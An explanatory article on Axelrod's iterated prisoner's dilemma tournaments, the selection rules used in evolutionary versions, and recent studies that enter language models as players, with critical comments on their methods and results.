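# Axelrod-style and evolutionary tournaments with language-model agents

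## The iterated prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented the game around 1950. Albert Tucker gave it its name and the story about prison sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

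In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players face this choice for many rounds and see each other's past moves. Such a series of rounds is called a match, and in a round-robin tournament every entrant plays a match against every other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these tournaments famous around 1980 by asking people to submit computer programs as players. Researchers now run them with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some tournaments use the scores only to rank the entrants, while in evolutionary tournaments the scores also determine how many copies of each entrant appear in the next generation.

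### One round and many

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used the payoffs below, and later researchers have mostly kept them. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player on the left.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who expects the other to cooperate gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting. A player who expects the other to defect gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Defecting scores more in both cases, and both players face the same payoffs, so two self-interested players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any four payoffs ranked in this order make a prisoner's dilemma, provided that steady cooperation also scores more than taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would average 2.5 per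 round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

Repetition does not give players a reason to cooperate if both know when the match will end. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, since the other cannot respond afterward. Both can foresee this, so the next-to-last round cannot influence the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument requires a known last round. Without one, suppose the other player cooperates until you defect and then defects for good. Defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 in that round, but at most 1 instead of 3 in each later round. You gain 2 once and lose at least 2 in every round that follows, so defecting is worthwhile only if the match is likely to end almost immediately.

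Against someone who defects every round, the best reply is to defect every round too, so cooperating is not always right. Axelrod used this case in a short proof that, when future rounds matter enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does. He contrasted this with chess, where a player can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move. A player who assumes that in the iterated prisoner's dilemma will defect from the start, and the opponent will defect in return.

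### The classic strategies

A strategy is a rule that specifies what to do after any possible history of play. The eight below appear often. Their definitions follow *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which both test language models against classic strategies.

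| Strategy | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Copy the opponent's previous move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperate | As tit-for-tat, but with a 10% chance of cooperating after a defection |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | Defect | Copy the opponent's previous move |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect for good |
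| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Repeat own last move after a payoff of 5 or 3, switch after 1 or 0 |
| Random | Either, with equal chance | Either, with equal chance |

Win-stay, lose-shift, which some authors call Pavlov, cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. It therefore returns to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, which grim trigger never does. This is a weakness against an opponent who always defects, because win-stay, lose-shift then cooperates every second round and scores 0 each time. Generous tit-for-tat exists because plain tit-for-tat has trouble ending a cycle of retaliation. When tit-for-tat meets suspicious tit-for-tat, each keeps copying the other's last move, and the two take turns exploiting each other for the rest of the match.

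### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod (1980) reported the first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which he presented as a primer on playing the game well. He recruited mostly people who had published on game theory, and fourteen of them sent programs. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, in matches of exactly 200 rounds. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get more stable scores. Two programs that cooperated throughout a match would each score 600 points, and two that defected throughout would each score 200. The winner was tit-for-tat, the shortest program entered, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted. It averaged 504 points a match, or 2.52 per round.

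The eight best entries were all what Axelrod called "nice", and none of the others were. A nice program was never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves. The nice entries averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points from each other, so their ranking depended on their scores against the rest, especially against a program named Downing. Downing tried to estimate whether its opponent responded to its moves, but it started from the assumption that the opponent did not, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat's replies led Downing to cooperate, and tit-for-tat scored 597 points in the match. Grim trigger, entered by the economist James Friedman, defected for the rest of the match after Downing's first defection and scored 207.

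Tit-for-tat's match against an entry named Joss shows more plainly how quarrels lower both players' scores. Joss played tit-for-tat, except that one time in ten it defected after the opponent had cooperated. It did so on the sixth move. Tit-for-tat defected in reply, Joss answered that defection, and the two took turns defecting until Joss defected unprovoked again on move 25, after which both defected to the end. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

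All entrants to the second tournament received the analysis of the first. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported 62 entries from six countries, with entrants ranging from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics. This time the players did not know how long a match would last, because the rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last. In practice Axelrod drew five lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds, an average of 151) and used them for every pair. Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again, and nobody else did. It won again, with about 435 points per match, or 2.88 per round, where unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned 453 per match. All but one of the top fifteen entries were nice, and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not.

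Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod had mailed it to contestants before the first tournament as a sample program, and it would have won if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it finished twenty-fourth. Some contestants had concluded from the report on the first tournament that forgiving opponents could be exploited. One program, Tester, defected on the first move and then, if its opponent did not retaliate, on every other move after the third. Because Tester never defected twice in a row, tit-for-two-tats never retaliated. Tester itself came forty-sixth because it lost more points against opponents that retaliated than it gained by exploiting the others.

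Readers usually take from the tournaments the lesson that a strategy should be nice, retaliate at once when the other side defects, and forgive as soon as it stops. Axelrod added that a strategy should also be clear, because an opponent who understands tit-for-tat can see that exploiting it won't work.

Axelrod then simulated the tournament over many generations. The number of copies of each program in the next generation was proportional to its current number times its score, which depended on how common its opponents had become. Because no new programs entered, he called the simulation ecological and kept the word "evolutionary" for models with mutation. The eleven lowest-ranked programs fell to half their initial number of copies within five generations, and the bottom third had almost vanished by the fiftieth.

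Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, scored well by exploiting weak opponents. Its share of the population grew alongside tit-for-tat's for about two hundred generations, then fell as those opponents died out. By the thousandth generation Harrington was extinct, while tit-for-tat was the most common program and still growing faster than any other.

### How much of this was tit-for-tat's own doing

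Axelrod tested whether tit-for-tat's win was robust by reweighting the second tournament in six ways, each time making one kind of opponent five times as influential. Tit-for-tat won five of the six variants and came second in the other. This is decent evidence of robustness, though every variant used the same 63 programs.

Amnon (not Anatol) Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, pointed out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent within a match. It came first in Axelrod's ranking by total points but last in theirs by matches won, with none. They also replayed the first tournament's scores with the 15 programs split into three groups of five and each group's winner sent to a final. Across all 756,756 possible splits, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, while the program that had placed second, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, won 30%. Counting wins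 seems a poor criterion for a game in which both sides can gain, but the effect of the format is a stronger objection.

For years such claims were hard to check, because the code of the first tournament is lost and only the submitted programs survive from the second. *An Open Framework for the Reproducible Study of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) described a remedy, the Axelrod library, which is a free Python package that then held 139 strategies. Contributors can add a strategy by writing a few lines of code. The library runs ordinary tournaments as well as ones with accidental moves, random endings or populations in which successful strategies multiply. The code also shows exactly which strategy a name refers to, which can vary between studies. The generous tit-for-tat in one of the library's reconstructed tournaments forgives a third of defections,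 while the version in the language-model papers forgives a tenth.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the library and the surviving Fortran programs to rerun the second tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a tit-for-tat with extra rules for ending cycles of retaliation, won 31%, so it could well have won the original tournament with different random numbers. They then added 209 strategies from the library, for a field of 272. Borufsen's was now the highest-placed original entry, at sixteenth, and tit-for-tat finished below it. Most of the strategies above Borufsen's had been trained for the game by optimisation algorithms. Knight and colleagues concluded that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat. Many of its entrants had read about tit-for-tat's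 first victory and designed programs to cooperate with it.

### A tournament by hand

How well a strategy does in a tournament depends on which other strategies enter. Suppose tit-for-tat, always defect and always cooperate each play a 10-round match against the other two. Against always defect, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects too, so it scores 0 + 9 = 9 points and always defect scores 5 + 9 = 14. Tit-for-tat and always cooperate cooperate throughout their match and score 30 points each. Always defect scores 5 points in every round against always cooperate, so it finishes with 64 points to tit-for-tat's 39.

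| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | – | 9 | 30 | **39** |
| Always defect | 14 | – | 50 | **64** |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | – | **30** |

The defector wins easily, and most of its points come from a single opponent. If a second tit-for-tat replaces that opponent, the two copies get 30 from each other and 9 from the defector, so each scores 39, as tit-for-tat did before. The defector beats each copy 14 to 9 but finishes last with 28.

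Tit-for-tat played the same way and earned the same score in both tournaments. Adding one reciprocator doesn't always put it ahead. If the unconditional cooperator stays and a second tit-for-tat joins, the defector still leads by 78 to 69. With a third tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat leads by 99 to 92. Harrington similarly lost its advantage as the field changed over a thousand generations.

### Language models as entrants

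Entrants in Axelrod's second tournament had read the report on the first, and language models have similarly been trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma. Their good play is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that opens with cooperation and then copies its opponent may be working out a good strategy or repeating the best-known one. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make memorised answers less useful by varying the chance that a match ends after each round and by having models play each other, a matchup the older literature doesn't cover. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes another precaution, a prompt that never names the game, but a model may well recognise it from the payoffs.

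Language models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma well, whether or not they are reciting their training data. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that they did as well as the best of 240 classic strategies, or better, in an Axelrod-style tournament.

Unlike a short program, a language model can give a reason for each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 such explanations, many of which discuss how long the match may last or what kind of opponent the model faces. They argue that this reasoning helps to produce the moves rather than merely accompanying them.

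Tit-for-tat plays the same way whoever runs it, but language models from different developers play differently. When the two researchers gave models from Google and OpenAI identical prompts, Google's models exploited opponents who kept cooperating, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, which greatly lowered their own scores.

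## How scores decide which strategies spread

In an evolutionary tournament, scores affect which strategies spread only through the selection rule, the formula that converts scores into each strategy's share of the next generation. Axelrod's rule multiplied the number of copies of each program by its score. Researchers who run evolutionary tournaments with language models have mostly used other rules, and the same small lead in points can greatly increase a strategy's share under one rule but have no effect under another.

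### Squared scores and whole copies

Payne and Alloui-Cros began most of their tournaments with two copies each of 12 strategies, ten classic ones and two language models, which made 24 agents. A tournament had five phases. In each phase every agent played every other, and a strategy's score was its payoff per round, pooled over all its copies. The number of copies in the next phase followed from this formula:

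new copies = current copies × (strategy's score ÷ average score)²

The average counts each strategy once, however many copies it has. Squaring the ratio of a strategy's score to this average makes selection stronger, so a score 10% above the average multiplies the strategy's copies by 1.21.

Because a population consists of whole agents, Payne and Alloui-Cros rounded each result to the nearest whole number, and a strategy whose result fell below 0.5 died out. Rounding cancels much of the effect of squaring. A strategy with two copies needs a result of 2.5 to get a third, so its squared ratio must reach 1.25, which requires a score about 12% above the average. It loses a copy only if the result falls below 1.5, which requires a score about 13% below the average. Otherwise it keeps two copies, and because the next phase starts from two again, small leads don't accumulate. A strategy that scored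 10% above the average every time would stay at 2 copies through all four updates, but would grow to about 4.3 if the rule kept fractions.

Small differences in score affect common strategies more than rare ones. A strategy with six copies gains or loses one when its score is about 4% above or below the average, while a strategy with a single copy must score 22% above the average to get a second.

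The rounding casts doubt on one of the findings. In the tournament with the newer models and a termination probability of 25% (the chance, after each round, that the match ends there), all 12 strategies, including the one that moves at random, kept two copies through all five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call 25% a "sweet spot" where cooperation, reciprocity and exploitation balance. But an unchanged population shows only that no score was far enough from the average to cross a rounding threshold. Google's model averaged 2.72 points per round in that tournament and OpenAI's 2.66. If the average for all strategies was about 2.7, then even a strategy that earned 3 points per round, the score for unbroken mutual cooperation, would have fallen just short of a third copy.

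The rounded numbers may not add up to 24, so the rule has a last step. If there are too many agents, it removes them one at a time from the lowest-scoring strategy that still has any. If there are too few, it adds copies of the top scorer. Removing agents this way can eliminate a strategy that scored only slightly less than the others. When the termination probability was 75%, most matches lasted a single round. After the first phase, Google's model and suspicious tit-for-tat each went from two copies to four, while Gradual and Prober lost both of theirs. Gradual and Prober open by cooperating, as tit-for-tat does, so in such short matches they can't have played very differently from it, yet tit-for-tat kept both its copies. Most likely, rounding left 28 agents and the last step removed the four extra agents from Gradual and Prober, which happened to have the lowest scores.

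Payne and Alloui-Cros present their rule as a model of natural selection, in which a strategy is an inherited trait, its score represents reproductive success, and agents never decide to change their strategies.

### The Moran process and the neutral baseline

The Moran process comes from population genetics and changes one agent at a time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, applied it to programs that language models had written under instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Each of their 12 agents carried one of these three dispositions and drew a program of that kind at random for every match. A step of the process goes like this:

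1. Every agent plays a match against every other and adds up its payoffs.
2. The simulation picks one agent to copy, with a chance proportional to its total payoff.
3. The copy replaces an agent that the simulation picks at random, regardless of score.

The steps repeat until all 12 agents have the same disposition, a state called fixation. A disposition that dies out never comes back. In one run that started with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, the aggressive disposition reached fixation after 29 steps.

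Suppose four agents play tit-for-tat and eight always defect, in matches so long that the first round hardly counts. A defector gets about 1 point per round from each of its 11 opponents, 11 in total. A tit-for-tat agent gets 3 from each of the three others like it and about 1 from each of the eight defectors, 17 in total. The tit-for-tat agents hold 68 of the 156 points, so the simulation copies one of them 44% of the time, although they are only a third of the population. It removes a defector two times in three. In a single step, tit-for-tat has a 29% chance of gaining an agent and a 19% chance of losing one. Tit-for-tat's advantage grows as it spreads, because its agents earn most from each other. If these steps repeat until only one strategy is left, tit-for-tat has about an 80% chance of taking over.

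Whether 80% is high depends on how often a type would take over if scores made no difference. Each of the 12 agents would then be equally likely to be the one whose copies eventually fill the population, so a type's chance of fixation would equal its starting share. This neutral baseline is 33% for a type that starts with four agents, 67% for one that starts with eight, and 17% for one that starts with two. Willis and colleagues ran both a balanced start of four agents per disposition and a start with eight aggressive agents. If the aggressive disposition took over in half the runs from each start, it would be above its baseline for the balanced start but below its baseline for the other.

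Selection in the Moran process is moderate, and luck plays a large part. If a type always earns r times as much as the rest, its chance of taking over from i agents out of N is

(1 − r⁻ⁱ) ÷ (1 − r⁻ᴺ)

With a steady 10% lead, a type that starts with four of 12 agents takes over the population 47% of the time, compared with 33% with no lead. Under the rounding rule, the same lead does not earn a strategy with two copies a third. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), which uses the Moran process to study queues, also makes the general point that the fitter strategy is more likely to take over but not certain to.

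A percentage near the baseline may also differ from it only by chance. Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points around a baseline of 33%, so a disposition that takes over in 28 of 100 runs might have no disadvantage. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with newer models and 500 runs per setting, and listed the baselines beside the outcomes. With 500 runs, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and 28% would be fair evidence of a disadvantage. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the same 2.2-point figure in *Not a Monolith* to check results for Chinese models.

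The Moran process always ends with one type taking over the population, even when the types play alike. Willis and colleagues found that cooperative and neutral programs behaved almost identically in matches without mistaken moves. In that case, chance largely decides which of the two takes over, so how often the aggressive type does is more informative.

The process models a market where newcomers tend to choose strategies that have worked for others, and participants leave for reasons unrelated to their results.

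### Imitating a better-paid peer

Under Fermi imitation, an agent compares its payoff with that of one other agent and may decline to copy that agent's strategy. The Moran process does not include this choice. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) draws this contrast in its mathematical analysis of such rules.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used Fermi imitation to model 512 people who each run an AI assistant. A user's setup consists of one of three language models and an instruction to look after either the user or the group. In each generation the assistants play four games, and then every user looks at one random peer and adopts that peer's setup with probability

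1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × gap))

A user's chance of copying a peer depends on the gap between their payoffs, which is the peer's payoff minus the user's own. Payoffs are scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest. The selection strength, β, which sets how much the gap matters, was 1 in the main experiments. A user copies a peer with an equal payoff half the time. At β = 1, the largest possible gap raises the chance to 73%, and a gap of 0.1 raises it to only 52.5%. A user still has a 47.5% chance of copying a peer whose payoff is 0.1 lower.

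Selection this weak still matters over the 2,000 generations of a run. A setup with a steady lead of 0.1 over all others would grow from 10% of users to 90% in about 90 generations. The researchers also tried strengths of 0.25 and 4, which give a copying chance of 56% and 98% respectively at the largest gap. Stronger selection generally left fewer users with the group-minded instruction, but larger groups had a higher risk of bad outcomes at every strength.

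The effect of a given selection strength depends on the scale of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) explains that the two enter the Fermi formula only as a product, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling the selection strength β. Multiplying all payoffs by ten would therefore make Fermi selection ten times as strong, but it would not change the Moran process or the squared-score rule, which depend on payoff ratios. Adding 10 points to every payoff would not change Fermi imitation, which depends on payoff differences, but it would make the Moran process almost neutral.

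Willis and colleagues based the rule on the assumption that users can tell each other which model and instruction they use and roughly how satisfied they are, but not what program the assistant follows, since most users wouldn't know. A user who switches therefore gets a fresh program from the pool for the new model and instruction. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

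*The Cooperation Ceiling* also points out that copying a successful peer may not bring the same success, a weakness the Moran process shares. A defector may owe its high score to exploiting the cooperators around it, and when one of them copies it, there is one more defector and one fewer cooperator to exploit.

Without mutation, imitation would eventually end in fixation too. In this model, each user's language model and each user's instruction had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random, or two or three changes among the 512 users. These changes bring lost setups back, so the population keeps fluctuating. The researchers averaged the last 100 generations over 100 runs and reported each setup's share of users. The baseline for these shares also differs from the Moran baseline. Mutation favors none of the six setups, so if payoffs made no difference, each would average about 17%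 of users, and half of all users would have the group-minded instruction.

Other researchers assume that mutation is extremely rare. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applied Fermi copying to language models in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The paper assumes that new models enter so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population therefore almost always consists of a single model, and the calculation gives the fraction of time each model is the one present.

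### Keeping the top half

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the crudest of the four rules. Their 12 agents played a game for ten generations in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived and six new agents replaced the rest.

In Vallinder and Hughes's tournament, the six highest-ranked agents survive each generation, however small or large their lead over the rest. Luck can therefore decide who survives when scores near the cut-off are close. An agent that receives in the final round tends to finish ahead of one that gives, so Vallinder and Hughes had the agents play the game twice per generation, swapped the final-round roles the second time, and ranked agents by their average score.

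Each newcomer sees the strategies and final scores of all six survivors and is instructed to modify this advice into its own strategy. The agents also know from their instructions that the best-performing half will survive.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the transition between generations could represent users replacing agents that do worse than their peers' agents, or AI companies changing the prompts or underlying models of underperforming agents. In reality, these changes would not all happen at once.

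| Rule | What it stands for | What a lead of about 10% is worth | Can a lost type return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative score, rounded | Reproductive success | Nothing, for a strategy with two copies | Only if the researchers put it back |
| Moran process | Newcomers who favour what has worked | A 47% chance of takeover instead of 33%, from four agents of 12 | No |
| Fermi imitation, strength 1 | Users who compare notes | A 52.5% chance that a peer copies it, instead of 50% | Yes, by mutation |
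| Top half survives | Users or companies that drop the worst performers | Survival if it lifts the agent into the top six, otherwise nothing | Yes, if a newcomer reinvents it |

For Fermi imitation, the lead in the table is a tenth of the whole payoff range.

### When a language model supplies the mutations

In their "mutation" tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros only put a copy of the random player back into the population in each phase, so no new strategies appeared. When a language model rewrites strategies, as in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, new ones can appear, but the rewriting may also change the population regardless of scores. For example, a model that tends to make any advice it receives a little more generous will produce a more generous population even if generosity earns nothing.

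Vallinder and Hughes found that newcomers based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were often more generous than the survivors who had advised them, while newcomers based on OpenAI's GPT-4o were less generous. Cooperation rose over the generations with Claude and fell with GPT-4o, so some of that change may come from newcomers rewriting the survivors' strategies. They could not separate this effect from that of selection.

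Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison, random replacement, in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for money and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt. One market fined wrong answers, and another charged for output length. In a third condition there was no money, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two other randomly chosen agents each round.

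In the market that fined mistakes, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Without selection, it still rose from 38% to 67%. The second rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was about half the size of the first, so selection may not explain all of the market's improvement.

The market that charged for length gives clearer evidence. Accuracy there fell to 10%, the opposite direction from the drift, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. In eight of its ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the condition without selection.

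## Tournaments in which the model chooses every move

All of these selection rules start from scores. The most direct way to score a language model is to ask it for a move in every round of every match. Each move takes a separate request to the model, or call, and the price of calls limits how many opponents, repeats and strong models researchers can afford.

### From prompt to score

In the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, a round goes like this:

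1. The tournament program writes a prompt with the rules, the payoffs, the termination probability and the moves that both players have made so far. The prompt also sets the goal, which is to maximise the total score.
2. The model replies with a short explanation, followed by C for cooperate or D for defect.
3. The program gets the opponent's move, either from a few lines of code or from a call to another model.
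4. The program looks up both payoffs, adds the round to the history and draws a random number to decide whether the match ends.

A model keeps nothing between calls, so all its information about an opponent comes from the prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros included up to 20 earlier moves in the prompt and capped matches at 30 rounds. About one match in twenty reaches that cap when the termination probability is 10% per round.

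Prompts differ in how much they reveal about the game. The one in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* names the iterated prisoner's dilemma in its first sentence. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* labels the two moves with neutral letters, such as J and F, which change from match to match. A model may also misunderstand the rules, so Fontana, Pierri and Aiello devised a comprehension test for *Nicer than Humans*, in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played against random opponents of varying hostility.

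In most of the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, four of the 24 agents were language models at the start, and each played 23 matches per phase. With a termination probability of 10%, a match lasts 9.6 rounds on average, so a phase takes about 880 model calls and five phases take about 4,400. The run with the older models actually used 4,229.

### Seven tournaments, one run each

Each phase consisted of 276 matches, one for each possible pair of the 24 agents. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, each under a different condition, and collected 31,949 moves from the models.

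| Models | Termination probability | Moves by the models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 4,229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 1,800 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 5,290 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 1,729 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 1,572 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a random player put back each phase | 10% | 4,974 |
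| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, with only two classic strategies | 10% | 12,355 |

The last tournament had 20 agents, 12 of them language models, which is why it needed so many calls.

The GPT models come from OpenAI, the Gemini models from Google and Claude from Anthropic. All five were small, cheap models, and some were already old when the paper appeared in July 2025. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is older. The prompts were identical, but GPT-4o mini and Claude ran at a temperature of 0.7, while Google's models ran at their default. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so this could explain part of any difference between developers.

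Six of the ten classic strategies in the first six tournaments appear in the table of strategies above: tit-for-tat, its generous and suspicious versions, grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift and the random player. The other four work as follows:

- Alternator cooperates and defects in turn, whatever the opponent does.
- Prober opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate. If the opponent lets the defection pass, Prober plays tit-for-tat from then on, and otherwise it defects for the rest of the match.
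- Gradual answers a defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, then cooperates twice.
- The Bayesian player estimates, after every move, how likely it is that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate or always defect. It then plays the best reply to the likeliest of the four.

The field did not include always cooperate or always defect, so the only classic strategies that would not react to being exploited were Alternator and the random player. Both died out in the two ordinary runs with long matches.

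### Which strategies grew in long matches

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a tournament with a termination probability of 10% for each pair of models. All 12 strategies started with two copies and finished with these numbers:

| Strategy | Final copies, run with older models | Final copies, run with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 6 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 5 | 2 |
| Bayesian player | 3 | 7 |
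| OpenAI's model | 2 | 3 |
| Google's model | 2 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 |
| Gradual | 2 | 2 |
| Prober | 0 | 1 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 |
| Alternator | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

The language models survived but did not lead. In the run with the older models, OpenAI's averaged 2.67 points per round and placed seventh of 12, while Google's averaged 2.54 and placed eighth. The newer models placed sixth and seventh, with 2.80 and 2.79.

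Payne and Alloui-Cros see GPT-4o mini's third copy as a sign that cooperation is advantageous when matches are long. One copy in one run is weak evidence for this. GPT-4o mini outscored Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 0.01 points per round, and four classic strategies that scored higher than both gained no copies.

The leaders' growth also overstates their advantage in score. The Bayesian player went from two copies to four in a single update, as did win-stay, lose-shift in the other run. Under the squared-score formula alone, that requires a score 32% above the average, which is hardly possible when mid-ranked players earn 2.5 to 2.8 points per round and steady mutual cooperation pays 3. At least one of the new copies must have come from the rule's last step, which gives any spare places to the top scorer.

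Win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger did well against the older models but not against the newer ones. To explain this, Payne and Alloui-Cros point to Google's entrant. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 63% of its moves, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85%. They also compare the two models' total scores per match against win-stay, lose-shift, which averaged 29 points for the older model and 38 for the newer one, but these totals don't show how much better the newer model played. Unbroken cooperation earns only about 29 points in a match of average length, and the newer model's 20 matches almost certainly ran longer than usual.

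### Larger fields and newer models

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (September 2025) covers far more opponents, with 240 classic strategies playing under Axelrod's payoffs. The researchers repeated every pairing with 20 random seeds. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. For a single model, the 50-round version takes 240,000 calls, more than seven times as many as all seven tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros combined.

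The repeats should make the result steadier, but the paper is hard to rely on. It does not name its models, and it measures success partly by matches won, although tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. In a comparison with ten human players, it reports that the models earned a payoff of 4.25 against fixed strategies and cooperated in 81% of moves. If that is a payoff per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can earn at most about 3.4. The paper also contradicts itself on whether models or people adjust faster when an opponent changes strategy.

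The forum post *LLMs play Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a round-robin tournament with over 100 language models and about 10,000 games, or roughly two per pair. Within a series of models from the same developer, larger models defected less. Two games provide little evidence about any one pair, though a trend across many models is less sensitive to the small number of games per pair.

*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* is the closest successor to Payne and Alloui-Cros's design. Its 28 agents were 12 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, 13 classic strategies and three algorithms that learn during play. They competed over five phases and reproduced in proportion to their scores. The researchers varied the expected length of matches, the temperature and whether the agents' memory identified the opponent behind each past move.

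Most of the models kept cooperating even in short matches, where game theory predicts defection. Only OpenAI's GPT-5-mini adapted to match length. In the harshest run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Google's model adapted and OpenAI's didn't, so sensitivity to match length probably depends more on the model than on its developer.

The models of 2026 have played mostly in tournaments where the population does not change from phase to phase. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 16 mostly inexpensive models played each other and themselves, five times per pairing in each of 38 games. Nine stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, faced only fixed strategies, once per opponent in each game, so the study has no data on how these nine play against one another.

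*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in every possible match-up. When the models played a single round, all six defected. The researchers then let the same two players meet repeatedly, with a fixed chance of another round each time. They also tried three other ways to support cooperation: access to a player's record with others, a mediator that can move on the players' behalf, and contracts that attach payments to moves.

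Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection with replicator dynamics, in which a model's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Selection raised the rate of cooperation under repetition and the other three arrangements. Google's Gemini 3 models did best overall.

Researchers can also save calls by working out a model's strategy first and then calculating match results from it. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They asked each question 50 times, so 250 calls per model gave five cooperation rates, from which they could compute the exact expected result of any match.

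They held 30 round-robin tournaments this way, running each of 15 settings with and without matches between a strategy and its own copy. The settings differed in payoffs, termination probability or wording. Claude's strategy won 23 of the 30 tournaments and never finished below third. In almost every setting, Claude defected only after the opponent had exploited it. The margins were probably small, because nearly all the strategies cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation.

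The shortcut assumes that a model looks only at the previous round. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead, Claude defected if its opponent had exploited it two rounds earlier, even if both had cooperated since. So the strategy that won is not quite the one Claude would play in a full match. They also ran real matches between all the models, and in those of unspecified length every model cooperated in every round. This agrees with the calculated strategies but doesn't show how the models respond to a defection, since none occurred.

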